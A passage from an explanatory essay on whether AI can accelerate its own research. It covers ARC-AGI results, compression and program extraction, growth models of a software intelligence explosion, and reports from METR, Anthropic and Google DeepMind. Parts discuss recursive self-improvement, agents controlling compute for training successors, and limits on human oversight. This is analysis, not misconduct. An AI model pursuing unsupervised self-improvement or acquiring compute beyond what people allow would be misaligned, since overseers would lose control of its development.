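The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, because its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one small model on all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, so it could reuse what it learned from one puzzle on another.

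*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. In Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step revises the answers. Frieder used compression to save memory, pruning a language model and storing its experts at three bits per parameter, which let a 176-billion-parameter model run on four modest GPUs.

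CompressARC shows that optimising for compression can find some rules from very little data. Current scores suggest that prior knowledge helps far more, whether people build it into a network or a model learns it from internet text.

### Turning networks into readable programs

After solving a puzzle, CompressARC is left with 76,000 weights that nobody can easily read or apply elsewhere. An alternative is to search for readable programs from the start. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied MDL to explicit descriptions of the grids. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, which uses an evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress each puzzle. People can read every program it finds. It contains no neural network and takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.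 Together, AlexNot and the neural system that won in 2025 scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. A variant of AlexNot recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements.

Another approach is to train a network and then extract a program from it. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents MIPS, a method that automatically turns simple algorithms learned by networks into Python. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP program to reverse a list, for example, has each position copy the item the same distance from the other end. Huang and colleagues rewrote each trained network as an equivalent RASP program,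 which was long and unreadable, then removed parts and checked whether the rest still worked.

This often produced a short, readable program when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. We would expect this from MDL, because a network that had memorised its examples would have no short program to find and would fail on longer inputs. However, the tasks were small algorithmic ones, and people already knew how to solve most problems of this kind.

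Extracting an algorithm from a large model is harder. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) had language models write programs that imitate individual attention heads, the separate components that carry out attention. The researchers could replace a substantial fraction of the heads with these programs without changing the model's behaviour much. But each program explains only a small step in the model's calculation. A large model also stores many facts, and no short program can generate those that follow no rule. Extraction is therefore most likely to give people a usable algorithm when a small network has learned a single, well-defined task.

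### Short programs that take too long

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. A fairly short program could print the best move for every chess position by examining every possible continuation, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Leonid Levin, who also devised universal search, proposed a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A program that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps gets only 100 extra bits, although no computer could run it.

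*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets a stricter, fixed time limit *T* and picks the model that gives the shortest two-part description of the data while running within that limit. The length of that model is the epiplexity, *S*_*T*, which measures the structure an observer can find with this much computing power. The expected length of the data given the model is the time-bounded entropy, *H*_*T*, which measures what still looks random. Coin flips have a low *S*_*T* and a high *H*_*T*, because a very simple model describes them as well as any other.

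Time-bounded entropy differs most clearly from Kolmogorov complexity on the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which expands a 128-bit seed into a billion digits. The digits have tiny Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed reproduce them. But no practical method is known for predicting them without the seed, so time-bounded entropy counts them as random, as an observer without the seed should. Raising the time limit *T* can shorten the best total description but never lengthen it, because every model that met the old limit also meets the new one.

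A time limit also makes the shortest description computable. For a string of *n* bits, one can in principle run every program of up to about *n* bits for *T* steps and keep the shortest one that prints the string. That still means trying around 2^*n* programs, so practical systems have to accept a good description that may not be the shortest.

Even with a limit, the shortest program isn't necessarily the fastest. A few lines of code can define attention, but KernelSeek's fast kernel for it is thousands of lines long.

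## Whether each gain speeds up the next

A faster kernel or a better learning rule is worth much more if it also brings the next improvement sooner. Direct tests of this are rare, and AIDE²'s improved agent did no better at rewriting its own code than the agent Weco's engineers had built. People who expect gains to compound therefore rely mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. AI software can still become much more efficient.
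2. AI systems can find the improvements.
3. More efficient AI systems get more research done.
4. Improvements don't become harder to find faster than research speeds up.

If all four are true, progress could accelerate even if nobody built another chip. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

### Room for improvement

One objection to the first premise is that the most heavily used code is already close to its limits. The best attention kernels run at 85% of a chip's peak speed, 4-bit models have few bits left to remove, and proved lower bounds rule out very large savings in some basic calculations.

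None of these limits applies to how much a model learns from each calculation. The human brain is the usual evidence that models could learn more from each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate a person reaches adult ability with about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used about 500 times as many, or 5 × 10²⁶, to train Grok 4 in 2025.

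The comparison is very rough. Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible for the brain, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000. Evolution had also shaped the brain before any learning began, and Grok 4 knows far more facts than any person. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that today's learning algorithms are near the best possible.

### Whether AI can find new methods

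Agents are good at combining known techniques, but large gains may depend on new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. That method trains a model to teach itself from its own mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the method's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covers only one invention, and a model might do better on another.

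Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says Claude is already good at that work, so a few people choosing the direction could oversee far more research than before.

Claude may also be getting better at choosing research directions. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results come only from moments when the human choice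 was poor. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Measured algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a year of better algorithms is equivalent to having about 2.8 times as many chips.

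A steady stream of small improvements does not seem to explain most of the estimated progress in algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than tenfold, and they estimated that others explained less than another tenfold. Together that is under 100-fold, while the earlier estimate implied about 22,000-fold over the same period.

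Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training computation, so it looks small in small experiments. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, made up about nine-tenths of the gain at the scale of 2025's largest models.

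The transformer therefore resembles an asymptotic gain, and most of the other innovations resemble constant factors. Suppose an innovation saves no computation in a small training run, but the factor by which it reduces computation starts at 1 and doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. A company would get a 64-fold saving if its training runs grew a million-fold, but no saving if they stayed small.

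This weakens Anthropic's reply, since two ideas seem to account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. It doesn't refute the reply, because engineers still had to do a lot of incremental work to train models large enough to benefit from those ideas. The result also suggests that an agent limited to five-minute training runs could test an idea as important as the transformer and see little reason to keep it.

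### Why experiments need computation

Even an AI system with excellent ideas has to test them. No theory accurately predicts how well a new learning algorithm will work, so researchers train models with it and measure the result. They then need larger runs to find out whether the improvement also holds in larger models. If a company's number of chips stays fixed, its AI researchers could think ten times faster and still be unable to run ten times as many experiments.

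How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that research output is

2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*),

where *T* is the amount of thinking and *E* the number of experiments, both starting at 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output from 1 to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of thinking can raise it to 2. Economists call inputs like these complements. If thinking and experiments were good substitutes instead, output could keep growing with more thinking alone.

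In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether computing can substitute for researchers. Research computing appeared to be a substitute when they counted it in the ordinary way, but a strong complement when they measured it relative to the size of the leading models of the time. Which measure is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Neither result is secure, because the data cover only four companies.

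Better researchers can probably make up for some lack of computation. They choose more informative experiments, make fewer coding mistakes and stop hopeless runs early. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments, because if it needs half as much computation to train a given model, it can train it twice as often. But this doesn't help with experiments at the largest scale if the company uses the computation it saves to train still larger models.

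### Ideas get harder to find

The fourth premise conflicts with a general pattern in research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the research that went into them. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Across the US economy, the growth that each researcher produced halved about every 13 years.

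Gains could still compound if the difficulty rises slowly enough. An 18-fold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or five times for each doubling of research. Each doubling of transistors therefore needed only about 15% more research than the one before. If the chips themselves had done the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have sped up.

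In the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of productivity takes about 8.6 times as much research as the last. If the economy did research only twice as fast after each doubling, its productivity growth would slow sharply.

### The returns parameter *r*

A simple growth model quantifies the fourth premise. Let *A* be software efficiency, *R* the total amount of research ever done, and *r* the number of times *A* doubles when *R* doubles. Then *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*, so doubling *A* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*).

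Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the rate of research is proportional to *A*. The time for each doubling follows in three steps:

1. If a doubling starts when total research is *R*, it needs (2^(1/*r*) − 1) × *R* of new research.
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/*r*) times as large, so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research.
3. AI now does research twice as fast, so this doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

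Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 11,600 years | 17,900 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 4 days | 2.5 years |

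If *r* is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 9.2 years. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

The feedback is still useful when *r* is below 1, because in practice companies keep adding chips. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and *r* is 0.7. Software then settles at about 2.3 doublings a year. At that rate, total research doubles about 3.3 times a year, once from the extra chips and 2.3 times from better software, and 0.7 × 3.3 gives the 2.3 software doublings. If better software didn't speed up research, software would double only 0.7 times a year. The feedback could therefore make software progress more than three times as fast without making it accelerate indefinitely.

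The need for experiments makes acceleration harder. If doubling efficiency multiplies research output by only 2^λ, where λ is less than 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − λ) times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so progress slows. With the same λ, progress would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

### Estimates of *r*

Bloom and colleagues' figures correspond to an *r* of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software. They found about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed development records, and about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition models.

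In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden started from 1.4. They raised this figure because better software can make models more capable as well as cheaper, and lowered it because computing power for experiments would stop growing and improvements may become harder to find. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. As the table shows, that range includes both near-stagnation and an explosion within a few years.

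Much of the uncertainty comes from what counts as research input. Efficiency that doubles every eight months doubles 1.5 times a year. Suppose that over the same period, the number of researchers doubled and computing for experiments quadrupled each year. Then *r* is 1.5 if only researchers count and 0.75 if only computing does. It is hard to separate the effects of researchers and computing in the data because companies hired people and bought chips at the same time.

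Gundlach and colleagues' result is another reason to be careful. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs, it depended partly on the chips that made those runs possible. Estimates based on that period would then overstate how much research could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### What happens at a ceiling

Whatever the value of *r*, efficiency can't grow for ever. If the best possible software were 1,024 times as efficient as today's, only ten doublings would remain. With *r* at 1.2, the last one would take about four months, and progress would then stop.

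A gradual slowdown is more realistic. One simple way to model it is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − *A*/*M*, where *M* is the highest possible efficiency. The growth rate is then proportional to

*A*^(1 − 1/*r*) × (1 − *A*/*M*).

With *r* at 1.2, the growth rate peaks when *A* is one-seventh of *M*, fewer than three doublings below the ceiling. A high ceiling therefore allows a long period of acceleration before the slowdown. Software already past that point, such as a kernel running at 85% of its hardware limit, would never accelerate.

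Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient, or 20 to 53 doublings, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the limit.

### Forecasts of a software-driven acceleration

Davidson and Houlden used these ranges to simulate what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in the same time. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such an acceleration, with AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year.

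The most important recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

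Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

The finding supports the third premise well, since AI seems to be speeding up a leading company's work as a whole, not only doing better on tests. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because one rough doubling of speed doesn't show whether the next improvement will add as much. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

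### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open language models, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a runaway acceleration. He calls this lossy self-improvement. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each generation brings a larger gain than the last and friction doesn't build up. He thinks friction will keep any of these conditions from holding, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

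One source of friction is that agents can optimise a single number much more easily than they can build a good general model. A lower loss on test text doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He recalls similar enthusiasm for automatic model design during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

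Lambert also expects little benefit from very large numbers of agents. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could assign tasks to each other, but he expects them to have the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Prime Intellect's optimiser contest supports this, since nearly all of the 18 models arrived at similar ideas.

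The third source of friction, which Lambert considers minor, is that people will still decide who gets the chips. No company is likely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI agents without supervision.

Lambert accepts that AI will make engineering much faster and use chips better. But he thinks these improvements speed up researchers' experiments by a fixed amount that doesn't grow by itself. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a gain of this kind. METR's assessment counts against him so far, because Anthropic's progress has sped up without obvious diminishing returns. He could reply that an S-shaped curve looks exponential near the bottom, and that a year of faster progress is too short to tell the difference.

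### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing don't produce good research judgement, or because the world can't build chips and power stations fast enough. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the work of building AI, while people still set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading there. In the third and most extreme, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends on how much computing they have and how quickly they find better algorithms.

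Anthropic's internal figures show that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. Claude's improvement on the training-speed test, from 3 to 52 times, is larger, but that test covers one narrow task.

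These numbers fit METR's estimate if only part of the work has become faster. By Amdahl's law, speeding up two-thirds of a process fourfold makes the whole process twice as fast. If the remaining third never sped up, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process at most three times as fast. This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey and METR's assessment cover different dates and measure different things.

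Anthropic has already met one such limit, when its engineers became able to produce code faster than people could review it. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Staff also have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

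A bottleneck in code review may be temporary, since AI can learn to review code better. Training runs are harder to speed up, because they depend on chips. Whether gains keep compounding depends largely on how much of the remaining work is like code review rather than waiting for a training run.

### Google DeepMind's statement

In late November 2026, news outlets reported that Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement for its recent progress. Their source was a *Financial Times* interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of the laboratory in August. The Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), reports that he attributed both the jump in Gemini's abilities and the faster pace of releases to self-improvement. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

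Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary explanation. He said that investments the laboratory chose six or seven months earlier had paid off one after another, and that nothing had changed overnight. He added that Google benefits from controlling its own chips, data centres and software. Google plans to spend $205 billion on AI this year, so the effect of self-improvement would be hard to separate from that of more computing. Part of his job is to settle disputes between teams over scarce chips, the kind of friction Lambert describes.

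He had been more specific on the company's podcast on 19 November. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he said that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop future Gemini models and use it to run experiments, but said that a complete loop, in which AI develops one generation after another without people, was still far off. Google has not disclosed how much computing the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from them.

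Google's October safety report on the first of the new models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious. One heading states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report says that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

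The interview and the safety report can both be right, because AI may have helped engineers finish several models sooner without making the whole research process much faster. In that case, Google has evidence that AI helps build AI, but not yet that each generation speeds up the next.
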